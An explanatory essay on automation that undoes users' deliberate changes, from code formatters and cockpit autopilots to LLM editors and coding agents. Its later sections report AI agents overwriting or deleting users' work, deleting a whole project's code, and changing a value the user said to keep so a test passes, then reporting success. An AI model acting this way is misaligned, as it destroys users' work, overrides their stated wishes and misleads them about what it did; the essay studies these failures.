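Abeysooriya and colleagues argue that converted gene names matter even if they rarely affect a paper's conclusions, because they are a visible sign of a larger problem: spreadsheets let errors arise without warning among thousands of rows, where authors and reviewers are unlikely to find them.

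### Formatters and the choices they leave to users

A code formatter rewrites the layout of a program, including its spaces, line breaks and quotation marks. It reads the code into a structure that records what the program does, then prints that structure in a standard style, so any arrangement a programmer made by hand disappears. Someone who writes nine numbers as a three-by-three grid may find them on a single line after saving. Teams accept this because it spares them arguments about layout and keeps style changes from cluttering the code's version history.

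The loss is also limited, since reformatting can remove a programmer's grid but won't change her 60-second timeout. Black, a formatter for Python, can check that the code's structure is equivalent before and after formatting, apart from a few listed exceptions such as spacing inside documentation text.

Even so, formatters give users a few ways to mark their formatting as deliberate. In Black, a programmer can put the comment `# fmt: off` above her grid and `# fmt: on` below it, and the tool will leave everything between them unchanged.

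Black also checks for a comma after the last item in a list. It puts a short list such as [1, 2, 3] on one line, but if the programmer writes [1, 2, 3,], it gives each item its own line, which is convenient for a list she expects to grow. According to Black's documentation, early versions "used to ruthlessly collapse" such lists. The comma is a less reliable sign of the programmer's intent than the comment, because Black itself adds one whenever it splits a list that is too long for the line. If the programmer later deletes most of the items, the comma remains and Black keeps the list spread out, although nobody asked for that.

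Prettier, a formatter used mainly for JavaScript, has a similar trouble with objects, which are lists of named values inside braces. If the programmer starts a new line straight after the opening brace, Prettier keeps the object on several lines. Otherwise it puts the object on one line if it fits. Prettier's *Rationale*, a page on the tool's design choices, calls this "a workaround, not a feature" and explains why. When a programmer adds a property that makes a short object too long for one line, Prettier spreads the object over several. If she then removes the property, the object stays spread out because Prettier treats the line break it inserted as hers.

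Prettier's developers never found a rule for predicting from an object's contents whether people would want it on several lines. Version 3.5 added an option that, when set to "collapse", makes the formatter ignore the line breaks users type in an object (Prettier, 2025). A team that chooses this setting gets a consistent layout, but its members lose their only way to ask for a different one.

Formatting can also disable an instruction meant for another tool. In JavaScript code, a comment can tell the checker ESLint to ignore a particular problem on the next line. If that line grows and Prettier splits it in two, the problem may end up on the second line, where the comment no longer covers it. To avoid this, Prettier's page recommends comments that cover a range of lines or a whole statement.

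### The import that disappears before anyone uses it

Prettier only changes layout, so it does not sort or move imports, the lines that make code from elsewhere available to a program. By contrast, goimports, a standard tool for the Go language, adds missing imports and removes unreferenced ones, and an editor can run it on every save (Go, 2025). With this setup, if a programmer types an import and saves the file before writing the code that needs it, goimports deletes the line.

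Some code formatters delete unused imports from Go programs because the programs won't compile with them. This can undo a deliberate change that the programmer hasn't finished. The file looks the same whether she has just removed the last use of a package or has not yet written the first, but she wants the import deleted only in the former case.

findleyr (2022), in *x/tools/gopls*, a maintainer of the Go tools, reported that users regularly complained about this, and admitted to finding it annoying too. At first the maintainer proposed to stop deleting unused imports by default, but withdrew the idea after another participant asked when the leftover ones would ever get cleaned up. Later suggestions tried to separate the two cases. The editor could detect that the user had just typed the import, which uses the history of the file instead of its current contents. Or it could turn the line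 into a comment, so that the program compiles and the text survives.

The complaint was still current in 2025, when a programmer in the discussion *VSCode keeps deleting my import line* wanted the editor to report the problem and "Not change my code without my permission." This programmer understood exactly why the editor was deleting the line. Another participant suggested putting an underscore before the import, which marks it as deliberate in Go even though nothing refers to it, but the programmer has to remember to remove the underscore later.

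Coding agents run into the same clean-up. *Cleanup unused imports creates infinite loop*, a bug report about a June 2025 version of the Cursor editor, describes an agent that added an import and saved the file. The editor removed the line, the agent added it again, and the cycle repeated. The person who reported the bug suggested that the agent add the import and the code that uses it in one step, which would also work for people if they remembered to do it.

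### Language models as editors

A language model asked to correct a text must judge whether each phrase is a mistake or what the writer intended, as a keyboard does when it autocorrects a word. Researchers on grammar correction distinguish fluency editing, in which the model may rephrase freely, from minimal editing, in which it should fix errors in grammar, spelling and punctuation and otherwise keep the writer's wording. In minimal editing, overcorrection means changing text that was already correct.

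Tests of minimal editing penalise this on purpose. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) explains that the standard benchmarks, which use texts by people learning English, count a wrong change as worse than a missed error. The usual score is

F₀.₅ = 1.25 · P · R / (0.25 · P + R)

where P is the share of the editor's changes that are right and R is the share of the errors that it fixes. A cautious editor with P at 0.8 and R at 0.4 scores 0.67. An eager one with the two numbers swapped scores 0.44.

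According to *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026), language models given a plain instruction such as "Correct the grammatical errors" systematically swap in synonyms and rephrase clauses that were already correct. The paper partly attributes this to the instruction, which states a goal without saying which edits are allowed.

*Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) describes a method in which a model corrects the same text several times, and only the individual edits that enough attempts share are accepted. Requiring more agreement leaves fewer but more reliable edits. Voting should work well against unneeded edits that the model makes only occasionally, but it can't do much about a preference that shows up in every attempt.

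Such stable preferences do seem to exist. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had revised a draft after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three models, with instructions that ranged from general improvement to minimal edits or grammar alone. They then converted every version into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings were close together. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them much further and mostly in the same direction.

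In one example, a student concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars." Claude Haiku, told to correct only grammar, removed "perhaps", which was not a grammatical error, and added that the country would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. The experts' comments may account for some of the change, since experts could request new content in them even when the instruction ruled it out. *Voice Under Revision* (2026), a study of how models revise personal narratives, describes similar research in which grammar-only prompts made writing more formal and sharply reduced the use of the first person.

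Abdulhai and colleagues also had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with a language model available. Heavy use of the model was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took neither side, and heavy users more often said their essay was not in their own voice. This is weaker evidence than the essay comparison because, although the researchers randomly assigned access to the model, participants chose how much to use it, and those with no firm opinion may have used it more.

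Code gives a cleaner measurement, because researchers can know in advance how small the right change is. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, took 400 short Python functions that worked, put one or two small bugs into each and asked models to fix them. The smallest sufficient repair was to reverse the bug, which in half the cases meant changing a single token (a word, number or symbol of code). They scored each repair that passed the tests by its excess,

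E = d(M; C) − d(G; C)

where C is the function with the bug, G the known repair, M the model's version and d the share of tokens that differ. An E of zero means that the model changed no more than it had to.

Across 50 combinations of model and settings, the average excess was 0.195, meaning that the models changed nearly a fifth of a function's tokens beyond what the bug required. For one bug that needed a one-line correction, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, mostly to check and clean the input, which none of the tests required. Models that were worse at coding did not tend to make more excess edits. GPT-5.5 on its high reasoning setting repaired 82% of the functions, but its excess was more than four times that of Claude Opus 4.7. People with programming experience also reviewed 100 of the largest repairs. Of those they could reach a verdict on, they judged 82% to contain unnecessary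 edits and the rest to be valid alternative fixes.

When Zhu and colleagues added a request to "keep as much of the original code as possible", the average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and the share of functions repaired rose by 2.3 percentage points. They suggest that the request leads a model to treat the existing code as evidence of what the user wants. Training can also reduce the excess. A model they trained by reinforcement learning reached an excess of 0.050 on kinds of bug it had not seen in training, while one trained on worked examples did well mainly on the kinds it had seen.

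A model's judgment of whether code needs changing may also depend on who wrote it. *CROCODIL* (2026) had models edit their own code and code from other models. The four open-weight models in the comparison changed their own code up to 14% less than the others'. If this is because they prefer their own conventions, they may also make more changes to code that a person has edited by hand, though the comparison included no human authors.

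*CROCODIL* then trains models with a penalty for large changes, which should reduce this kind of rewriting. The penalty would do little for the programmer with the slow reports, because changing her timeout from 60 back to 30 edits only one token.

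## What happens when pilots or drivers and their automation act against each other?

Autocorrect and code formatters change text after the user has typed it. In an aircraft or a car, the person and the automation can operate the same controls at the same time, and if the automation undoes the person's action, it can cause damage within seconds.

*Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes a mild case that happened to Degani. Driving in slow traffic on a rainy night, he set the cruise control to 40 miles per hour. When the traffic sped up, he used the gas pedal to drive at 60 for about ten miles and forgot the cruise control was on. His exit ran downhill, then up to a busy intersection. He took his foot off the pedal to let the car slow down, but just below 40 the cruise control took over again and the car surged into the intersection, which happened to be empty.

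Pressing the gas pedal had temporarily overridden the cruise control without cancelling it. If the driver had pressed the brake instead, the cruise control would have stayed inactive until he pressed "resume". Nothing on the dashboard showed whether the cruise control was overridden or cancelled. The switches also looked the same whether he had overridden a set speed or had never set one, so even a driver who understood the system perfectly could not have told the two apart by looking.

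### Modes, mode errors and surprises

Like the text editor in Norman's story of the ruined manuscript, a cruise control has modes, states that determine what the same input will do. Lifting the foot slows the car if the cruise control is on but no speed is set, whereas if the driver has overridden a set speed, it lets the cruise control resume controlling the speed. Norman used the term "mode error" for an action that suits one mode but is taken while the system is in another. Such errors often result from mode confusion, a user's mistaken belief about which mode the system is in.

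Sarter and Woods (1993) argued in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* that cockpit automation can change modes by itself, whereas a simple text editor changes mode only when its user does something. The automation may change modes when the aircraft reaches a target altitude, for instance, or when its speed leaves a safe range. A pilot can therefore make an error by doing nothing, because an action that was right a minute ago is no longer enough.

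Earl Wiener, who observed crews when airlines first introduced this equipment, reported that pilots kept asking "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?" Woods and Sarter credit the idea of an automation surprise to work they published with Billings in 1997, although the phrase already appears in their 1993 report. They found that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without a command immediately beforehand, the user does not fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing. Degani's car met the first and third conditions, and his forgetting had the same effect as the second.

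### What experienced pilots did not know

Sarter and Woods studied the flight management system, a set of computers that can fly a route the pilots have entered. They sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots of the Boeing 737-300 at one airline and received 135 replies. About two thirds of those who replied agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% said they still did not understand some of its modes and features. Because so few replied, the survey may over-represent pilots who had incidents to describe, but their descriptions are still useful.

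Twenty-eight of them concerned mode changes that nobody had commanded. Most often, a pilot had chosen a rate of climb or descent and the system switched to another mode because the airspeed had moved out of range. This kind of reversion is meant to protect the aircraft, but pilots found it hard to follow on their displays. Six pilots reported the opposite problem of being unable to get the aircraft out of its automatic approach mode. In one case, air traffic control told a crew to stop descending and to turn. They selected one mode to hold the altitude and another to change the heading, but neither would engage, so they switched off all the automation.

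Sarter and Woods tested 20 pilots on a simulated one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had an average of about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits, and six were finishing their training. Few had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, but the pilots did much worse when asked how they would abandon a takeoff at 40 knots.

During takeoff, the autothrottle moves the thrust levers to the takeoff setting. Below 64 knots, if a pilot pulls the levers back and lets go, the autothrottle advances them again. From 64 knots onwards, it leaves them wherever the pilot puts them. A pilot who wants to stop at 40 knots therefore has to disconnect the autothrottle as well as pull the levers back. Sixteen of the 20 pilots did not disconnect it, and three of those sixteen realised their omission when asked about it directly. Of the four who did disconnect it, one thought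 this was standard procedure and did not know what would happen otherwise.

The pilots were describing what they would do, so these numbers measure knowledge rather than behaviour. In a real takeoff, a pilot might keep a hand on the levers, as two of the participants said they would. But the gap in their knowledge matters, because pulling the levers has a lasting effect at 70 knots but only a temporary one at 40.

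Only three pilots could list all three ways of leaving the approach mode once the aircraft had locked on to the landing beams, and seven knew none. Later, the experimenters cut off the signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. The display marked the failure by removing symbols, and people are bad at noticing that something has gone. (The programmer whose 60-second timeout has disappeared from a file has the same problem.)

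Experience helped pilots with some tasks but did not remove the gaps in their understanding. They relied on a few methods they knew well, so they rarely met situations that would have exposed those gaps. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said afterwards.

Many automation surprises begin with a pilot's mistake rather than with automation undoing what the pilot meant to do. *Understanding Automation Surprise* (Trippe and Mauro, 2015) analysed 234 surprises that US airline crews reported in 2012. Of the 213 whose trigger could be identified, 66% began with a pilot's error in operating the automation. In about half of those cases, the pilot was trying to comply with an instruction from air traffic control. Often the system then did exactly what someone had entered, which was not what that person had intended. Designing a system to defer more reliably to its user's last input would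 not prevent surprises of this kind.

### Nagoya, 1994: a slip obeyed and a deliberate push resisted

An accident in Japan involved both faults. On 26 April 1994, the first officer of China Airlines flight 140 was landing an Airbus A300 by hand at Nagoya when he accidentally triggered the go lever while handling the thrust levers. The go lever commands a go-around, in which the aircraft abandons its landing and climbs away. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) reconstructs the next 100 seconds.

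Thrust increased and the aircraft levelled off at about 1,040 feet. The captain pointed out what had happened, told the first officer to disengage the go-around mode, and had him push the control wheel forward to descend to the normal path. Thirteen seconds after the slip, both autopilots came on, though the cockpit recording contains no clear statement that anyone intended this. Because the aircraft was still in go-around mode, the autopilots tried to make it climb.

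The pilot and autopilot were now controlling different parts of the tail. The control wheel moves the elevators, hinged surfaces at the back of the horizontal stabilizer. The autopilot can also tilt the entire stabilizer, which has about three times the elevators' area. While the first officer held the elevators down, the autopilot tilted the stabilizer from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up, close to its limit, in about 18 seconds.

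At first the first officer's push on the wheel and the autopilots' movement of the stabilizer roughly cancelled out. The aircraft flew level and then began to descend, so its path gave little warning of how far the stabilizer had moved, and no alarm sounded. The first officer disconnected the autopilots 31 seconds after they came on, but the stabilizer stayed where it was. Soon afterwards, a protective function detected that the wing was nearing a stall and added thrust, which pushed the nose up further. The captain took over, pushed the wheel as far as it would go and found that the nose kept rising. He gave up on the landing and added thrust to go around. The nose rose past 40 degrees, the aircraft stalled, and 264 of the 271 people on board died.

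The first officer triggered the lever by mistake, but the flight system treated this as an instruction. The autopilot countered the first officer's deliberate push on the wheel as it would have countered a gust of wind.

Mode confusion is only part of the explanation. The captain named the go-around mode aloud twice after the autopilots came on, so he was aware of it at those moments, but the crew apparently did not know how to leave it. Pressing the landing-mode button had no effect unless they had first selected other modes for both the aircraft's direction and its vertical path. The Commission offers three possible reasons why the captain kept telling the first officer to push. He may not have realised that the autopilots were on, he may have believed that the first officer had cancelled the go-around, or he may have thought a pilot could overpower the autopilot, as his experience on Boeing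 747s suggested.

The third belief was understandable, because the A300 did let pilots help the autopilot by pressing on the wheel while the plane was lining up with the landing beams. In go-around mode, though, the same pressure made the stabilizer move the other way. The flight manual contained a caution about this, but the Commission judged the manual hard for pilots to understand.

Airbus had designed a modification that would disconnect the autopilot if a pilot applied force to the wheel in go-around mode above 400 feet. The accident aircraft was above that height the whole time its autopilots were on. But Airbus had only recommended the change, and China Airlines had not yet modified this aircraft. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission listed both facts among the causes. Within months of the accident, the French, Japanese and US authorities had made the modification compulsory.

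The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 1994) went further. It recommended that the autopilot disconnect when a pilot applied a specified input to the controls, at any altitude and in any mode, and that the crew get a noticeable alert whenever the stabilizer moved. The disconnection would make a pilot's force on the controls count as a command. The alert would address a separate problem, which was that the autopilot had spent 18 seconds undoing the first officer's inputs by moving the stabilizer, which he wasn't watching.

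### Schiphol, 2009: a landing that had not begun

Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800, was approaching Amsterdam when its left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, showed minus 8 feet. According to the Dutch Safety Board (2010), the autothrottle then reduced thrust as if the aircraft were in the last phase of its landing. A diagram in AeroSafety World (2010) shows this "retard flare" mode coming on as the aircraft left 2,000 feet.

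Meanwhile, the autopilot kept the aircraft on its path to the runway. With the engines idling, it could do so only by raising the nose, which slowed the aircraft. The Flight Safety Foundation recounts that air traffic control had brought the flight in high and close to the runway. A crew that has to lose height and speed expects low thrust, so the wrong setting looked right for a while.

When the stall warning came, the crew pushed the thrust levers forward, but the autothrottle was still engaged and pulled them back. By the time thrust returned, the aircraft was too low to recover. Nine people died and 120 were injured.

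The autothrottle returned this crew's levers to the position its mode called for, as it would have done to 16 of Sarter and Woods's 20 pilots at 40 knots. But at Schiphol it had the wrong height, whereas in the simulator question it would have had the right speed. If the autothrottle had disconnected whenever someone moved the levers, the crew's thrust setting would have stayed in place, but the original loss of power would still have happened. To prevent that loss, the autothrottle would have needed a second height reading to compare with the first, or some check on whether an aircraft at 2,000 feet could suddenly be 8 feet below the ground.

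Dekker's *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (2009) called the accident an automation surprise. The Dutch Safety Board's final report gave more weight to the crew's conduct, including their failure to act on signs that they should abandon the approach. These accounts are compatible, because the crew had cues they could have acted on, and the automation was acting on a false reading that they had no reason to expect.

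### The 737 MAX: twenty-one corrections

The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, also began with a faulty sensor on the left side. Boeing had given this version of the 737 new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to make it handle like the previous one. If MCAS received data indicating that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, it tilted the stabilizer to bring the nose down.

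In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues explain why the pilots' most natural response, pulling back on the control column, did not stop MCAS. On a 737, a pilot can normally stop the automatic trim (the system that tilts the stabilizer) by moving the column the other way. A switch under the cockpit floor detects the opposing movement and cuts off the trim motor. But Boeing designed MCAS to make the column feel heavier while a pilot was pulling back. The switch would have stopped MCAS in that situation, so the designers disabled the switch whenever MCAS was active.

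Pulling back on the control column therefore stopped the nose from being pushed down if the autopilot was doing it, but made no difference if MCAS was. Nothing in the cockpit showed the pilots which of the two was responsible. Barshi and colleagues point out that the system was completely predictable to its designers but would have seemed to a pilot to respond at random.

They classify this as a mode error, but the term fits the first crash, Lion Air flight 610, only loosely. That crew had never been told that MCAS existed, and people can hardly confuse two modes when they don't know that both exist.

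Pilots did have one control that worked, a thumb switch that moves the stabilizer directly. From takeoff, the Lion Air captain faced a false stall warning that shook his control column and several alerts that instruments disagreed. Raising the flaps, a routine step after takeoff, armed MCAS, and it pushed the nose down. The captain had the flaps partly lowered again and restored the trim. MCAS would not have acted again with the flaps down, but somebody raised them. From then on, each time MCAS moved the stabilizer, the captain used his thumb switch to move it back.

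This happened 21 times. The captain never mentioned it, and Barshi and colleagues suggest that he may not have been fully conscious of doing it. He then handed control to the first officer, perhaps to prepare for the landing. The first officer's corrections were smaller than MCAS's, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

One correction might have been ambiguous, but 21 in the same direction were strong evidence that the person flying did not want the nose lower. The thermostat that made a user press a button four times at least counted the presses, whereas MCAS responded to the captain's last correction exactly as it had to his first.

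Boeing redesigned MCAS before the aircraft returned to service. It now compares the sensors on both sides and does not act if they disagree. It acts only once each time the nose gets too high, so it does not undo a pilot's correction. It can no longer tilt the stabilizer further than a pilot can counter by pulling on the column. The first change makes MCAS less likely to act on a false reading, and the other two limit the harm if it does.

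### Lane-keeping and the driver's intent

Aircraft designers came to treat force on the controls as a sign of what the pilot wants. Lane-keeping assistance in cars treats force on the steering wheel the same way, and also relies on the turn signal. The system follows the lane markings with a camera and steers the car back if it nears a line, unless the turn signal is on, in which case it treats the movement as a lane change. The system also yields if the driver turns the wheel firmly enough against the correction.

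Both the turn signal and the force on the wheel can mislead. A driver who moves over to give a cyclist more room may well not signal, because she isn't changing lanes. Her car then moves like one whose driver has dozed off, so the system steers it back towards the cyclist until she pushes harder. Designers can lower the force at which the system gives way, but then the weight of a sleepy driver's hand might be enough to cancel a correction he needs. Hardly anyone signals while drifting, so a turn signal is clear evidence of intent, like the comment that tells a code formatter to leave a grid alone, but people often omit both.

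Many cars now combine such assistance with more advanced automation, which exposes drivers to mode confusion. In the usual classification, a Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. A Level 3 system does all the driving under certain conditions, and the driver doesn't have to supervise it. *Raising Awareness for Confusion* (Plum and Shi, 2025) notes that buyers can get both in one vehicle. Some Level 2 systems also let drivers take their hands off the wheel, so drivers who do so can no longer tell from that alone whether they or the car is responsible for the driving.

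Plum and Shi distinguish between understanding what each mode does and knowing which one is active now. Drivers need both, but researchers cannot observe either directly, so they infer them from where drivers look, how they react when the automation fails, what else they do at the wheel and how they answer questionnaires. As far as Plum and Shi know, no standard measure exists.

One example is a driver who answers a text message while a Level 2 system is on. She may think the car is in Level 3, which is mode confusion, or she may know that she should be watching the road and text anyway. A confused driver may also behave correctly, by luck or because the car's design nudges her to.

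Behaviour alone can badly mislead researchers about which drivers are confused. Suppose that 80 of 100 drivers know which mode is active, and 8 of them text anyway. Of the 20 who are confused, 12 text. A researcher who counts every texting driver as confused gets the right total, 20, but includes 8 drivers who weren't confused and misses 8 confused drivers who didn't text. A clearer mode display would help the confused drivers but not those who knew the rules and ignored them. Plum and Shi recommend combining several measures to rule out such alternative explanations.

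### How far the comparison extends to coding agents

Many coding agents have modes that can be set to propose changes, ask before making each one, or make them without asking. A programmer who thinks her agent is only planning, when it can already write to her files, has confused its modes much as a pilot might confuse an autopilot's.

Whether the agent will reread the configuration file before writing to it is less visible and matters more for reversions. The programmer makes the same edit to her timeout either way, and usually nothing on her screen shows which will happen. Degani was in the same position when he took his foot off the pedal. The three conditions that Woods and Sarter list are also all present, since an agent takes many steps after a single request, few users know what its conversation contains, and its final message may not mention every change it made.

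The remedies from aviation carry over less well. Barshi and colleagues want designers to write out a system's states and transitions to find where one input has two effects. That is feasible for a trim motor, but a language model has no comparable list of states. Given the same files and request, it may keep an edit on one run and replace it on the next. The 737 MAX's behaviour only seemed random to its pilots, whereas a coding agent's behaviour can actually vary by chance. User training also could not supply a rule as exact as "disconnect the autothrottle below 64 knots".

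A pilot or driver can also resist while the machine is acting. The first officer at Nagoya was pushing on the wheel the whole time, and the modified autopilot would have detected the force and disconnected. The programmer, however, saved her file and moved on to something else, so she isn't there to resist when the agent writes the 30 back. The nearest equivalent to detecting force on the wheel is a conflict check like the one in Kubernetes, run just before the agent writes to the file.

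The agent usually has more time than the autopilot did. The crew at Nagoya had less than two minutes between the slip and the crash, and a question from the autopilot at 1,000 feet might have distracted them further. A change to a timeout can usually wait while the agent asks whether the user intended the 60.

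## Why do coding agents revert their users' edits?

A conflict check before each write would prevent only some of the reversions that programmers complain about, because coding agents also undo edits they have already read. Better information would help when the agent didn't know about an edit, but an agent that knew about the edit and still reverted it needs better judgement or less freedom.

### What users report

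The complaints go back to at least mid-2025. Around the release of Cursor 1.0, a programmer described correcting the agent's work by hand and then losing the corrections to its next edit, in a thread on Cursor's forum titled *Need guidance on how to handle manual changes to files*. Another participant explained that manual edits "are not part of the chat session", so the agent usually has no information about them.

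By spring 2026 that explanation no longer fitted Cursor, which was sending the agent a list of the edits the user had made between requests. Yet the programmer who started the thread *Agent reverts my manual edits in between queries* was still losing spelling corrections in version 3.0.16, and said this had gone on for many months. According to the reply, this was a known issue, and choosing a specific model instead of letting Cursor pick one made a noticeable difference.

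One participant in *Annoying agent behavior* edited the agent's written plan before telling it to start, and the agent ignored those edits too. Another had seen reversions, but too rarely to work out what caused them. In *Manual Code Edits Lost Between Agent Prompts*, the user fixed a fault in the agent's earlier work, and the agent's next change reintroduced it.

These threads show that the pattern recurs across products and over time, but not how common it is, since people whose edits survive have no reason to post. Users can also get the cause wrong. One user blamed Claude Code for repeatedly losing uncommitted work, then found that a tool of their own was resetting the folder at regular intervals.

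### Working from an old copy

In the timeout story, the agent had no information about the programmer's 60, because it was working from the old copy in its conversation.

Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, define a stale observation as something the agent read earlier that is still in its context but no longer matches what a fresh read would return. In their demonstration, an agent maintaining a shop's code read that orders of 100 or more qualified for free shipping. The threshold then dropped to 50 outside the agent's view. When the user asked whether an order of 60 qualified, the agent answered no.

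They also gave three models 40 questions to answer from a folder of documents. Each folder contained at least one false statement, and the test restored the true version as soon as the agent had read the false one. The table shows how many questions each model answered correctly.

| What the agent received after the change | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 15 | 24 |
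| A warning that the file had changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| A list of the differences, which it had to open before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| A correction to the old text in its context | 40 | 40 | 40 |

All three models answered all 40 questions correctly when the documents never changed, so the questions were not too hard. The warning helped only partly because it named the file without giving its new contents, so the agent still had to decide to reread it. Even the list of differences left the old statement in the conversation. The method in the last row replaced the old statement in place or, if the change was large, removed it and prompted the agent to reread the file.

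A harness may therefore help much less by telling the agent that the user changed a file than by updating the agent's copy. However, these agents were answering questions rather than editing code, and the test changed each document at the worst possible moment, so the scores don't predict how often programmers lose edits.

Telling the agent about an edit may also work only for a while. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 28 of them, an instruction from the user had dropped out of the agent's context, as can happen when the harness condenses a long conversation. If a programmer writes "I set the timeout to 60, keep it" in the morning, the message may no longer be in the agent's context by the afternoon.

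### Rewriting the whole file

An old copy of a file causes harm only when the agent writes something based on it. The amount of harm depends on the edit format, the form in which the model has to express a change.

With whole-file rewriting, the model outputs every line of the new file and the harness replaces the old file with it. To add a setting for the spreadsheet export, the agent must also write out the timeout line. It copies that line from its context, which still has the old value of 30, so it undoes the user's change to the timeout even though the task had nothing to do with timeouts.

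With search-and-replace, the model supplies a passage to find and another to put in its place. Suppose the user has changed a timeout from 30 to 60 since the agent last read the file, and the agent now adds a setting by replacing the file's last line. The timeout is elsewhere in the file, so the 60 survives even though the agent never read it. If the passage to find includes the old line with the 30, the harness finds no match and returns an error, which gives the agent a reason to reread the file and see the 60.

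That protection depends on what the agent does after the error. Codex makes most of its edits through a patch, which lists the lines to remove and add, and the harness prompts the model to try again if a patch is wrong. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), an account of an investigation by OpenAI's Codex team, says users had reported the model deleting and re-creating a file when its patch failed. The team was concerned that an interruption halfway through could leave the user without the file. Re-creating a file can also undo a user's edits, because the new file contains only what the model outputs. If the model works from an old copy in its context, it can bring back the 30 that the patch's failure had kept out.

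Agents can often choose between formats. Claude Code and Gemini CLI, for example, each provide one tool that writes whole files and another that replaces passages, according to Zhong and colleagues. Both also let the agent run shell commands, the instructions a programmer types in a terminal, and these can overwrite a file without any check. In all these cases the agent lacks information about the edit. A stricter format supplies it when it matters, without the user having to do anything.

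### Writing at the same moment

An agent can also overwrite an edit made after it read the file. Suppose it reads the configuration file, which contains the value 30, and the model spends a minute working out its change. During that minute, the programmer saves a new value of 60. The agent then writes the file with 30 in it. This is a classic lost update, and reading the file at the start of each request won't prevent it.

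*Position: Multi-Agent Systems Should Prioritize Concurrency Control* (2026) argues that language models make this old problem worse because they take so long to respond. A simple model shows how much the delay matters. If a user saves changes to a file at random times, once every five minutes on average, the chance of a save during a gap of w minutes is

1 − exp(−w/5)

The chance that a user saves a file between the agent's read and its write is about 3% if the gap is ten seconds and 33% if it is two minutes. Whether that save is lost depends on whether anything checks the file before the agent writes. Without a check, losses can be very consistent. *S-Bus* (2026) recorded silent overwrites in all 20 trials when four agents wrote to one shared entry and the last write won.

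In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether three coding agents check for concurrent edits before overwriting a file. They first replaced the model with a script that issued the commands, so that the outcome depended only on the harness. In all three agents, a shell command overwrote a concurrent edit. The file-writing tools of Codex CLI and Gemini CLI also overwrote it, but Claude Code's tool rejected a write based on an outdated read.

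With a real model, gpt-6.1-sol, connected to the same three harnesses, the concurrent edit survived in all 99 valid runs. The model either read the file again before writing or only added text to the end. If those runs are typical, the true loss rate is probably below about 3%, though a programmer whose agent writes hundreds of times a week could still notice a rate of 1%.

This looks much better than the 15 to 24 correct answers out of 40 that Liu and colleagues got from agents without a warning, but the models and the situation were different. An agent about to change a file has a reason to reread it, whereas an agent answering a question can reply from its context. Even a model that usually rereads files can stop doing so in a long session. The check in Claude Code's tool works even then, as long as the agent uses that tool.

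Some collisions may not involve the model's output. Another user in the Cursor thread, using a version built on 28 April 2026, reported that writes to a file hung or failed and that corrected sections reverted. That user suspected the part of the editor that applies changes.

### Tidying up work that belongs to the user

Git can list the files that have changed since the last commit, but it can't show who changed them. Suppose a programmer edits a timeout setting and starts a file of notes while the agent is building an export feature. Before finishing, the agent checks the list and finds two files that its task didn't call for. It mistakes both changes for leftovers from its own experiments, so it reverts the timeout and deletes the notes.

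In *Codex will overwrite any code changes it did not create*, a Codex CLI user reports that whenever anyone adds, moves or changes files while the agent is working, the agent restores them to the previous commit as "clean up". That is one person's experience, but Zhong and colleagues include a more drastic case, in which a user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created and it deleted all the project's code.

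Agents overwrote each other's work twice as often when Mediratta and colleagues gave them a history that labeled each change with its author. The researchers had expected the labels to stop agents from undoing each other's work. They counted an overwrite whenever an agent removed at least half of the lines that the previous agent had just added. When two agents alternated for four turns, 39% of runs with the history and 15% of runs without it included one agent restoring lines that the other had removed. The history also made old versions easier to bring back. Agents used Git commands for 31% of these restorations with the history and 7% without it. The first agent's request also passed its tests less often when there was an overwrite, in 37% of runs compared with 73% of runs without one.

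A label shows who wrote a line but not why, and the reason may be more useful. In another part of the study, two agents worked on conflicting requests at the same time. Telling each agent that the other existed did not significantly improve the results. When each agent received the other's request word for word, with an instruction to solve both together, conflicts fell from 67% of runs to 18%. The instruction may explain part of the drop, and the agents were working for two different people, but the result still suggests that a comment such as "60 because large reports take 45 seconds" would protect the timeout better than a note that a user had changed it.

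### Overruling an edit that gets in the way

Suppose a programmer sets a timeout to 60 and asks a coding agent to keep that value and make all the tests pass, but one old test expects 30. The agent reads the file, her message and the failing test, then changes the timeout to 30. The test passes, and the agent truthfully reports success. The agent had all the relevant information but gave the test more weight than her request, so more information would not have saved her edit.

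Tan and colleagues created this kind of pressure in an experiment where a simulated user edits code that an agent is repairing. The user applied the same faulty edit up to three times. The first message asked the agent to build on the edit, and the last insisted that the agent stop reverting it. In 64 of 90 sampled runs, ten for each model, the agents removed, replaced or worked against the final edit. GPT-5.5 did so in nine of its ten runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in eight. Claude often discarded the edit with a Git command and rewrote that part of the code.

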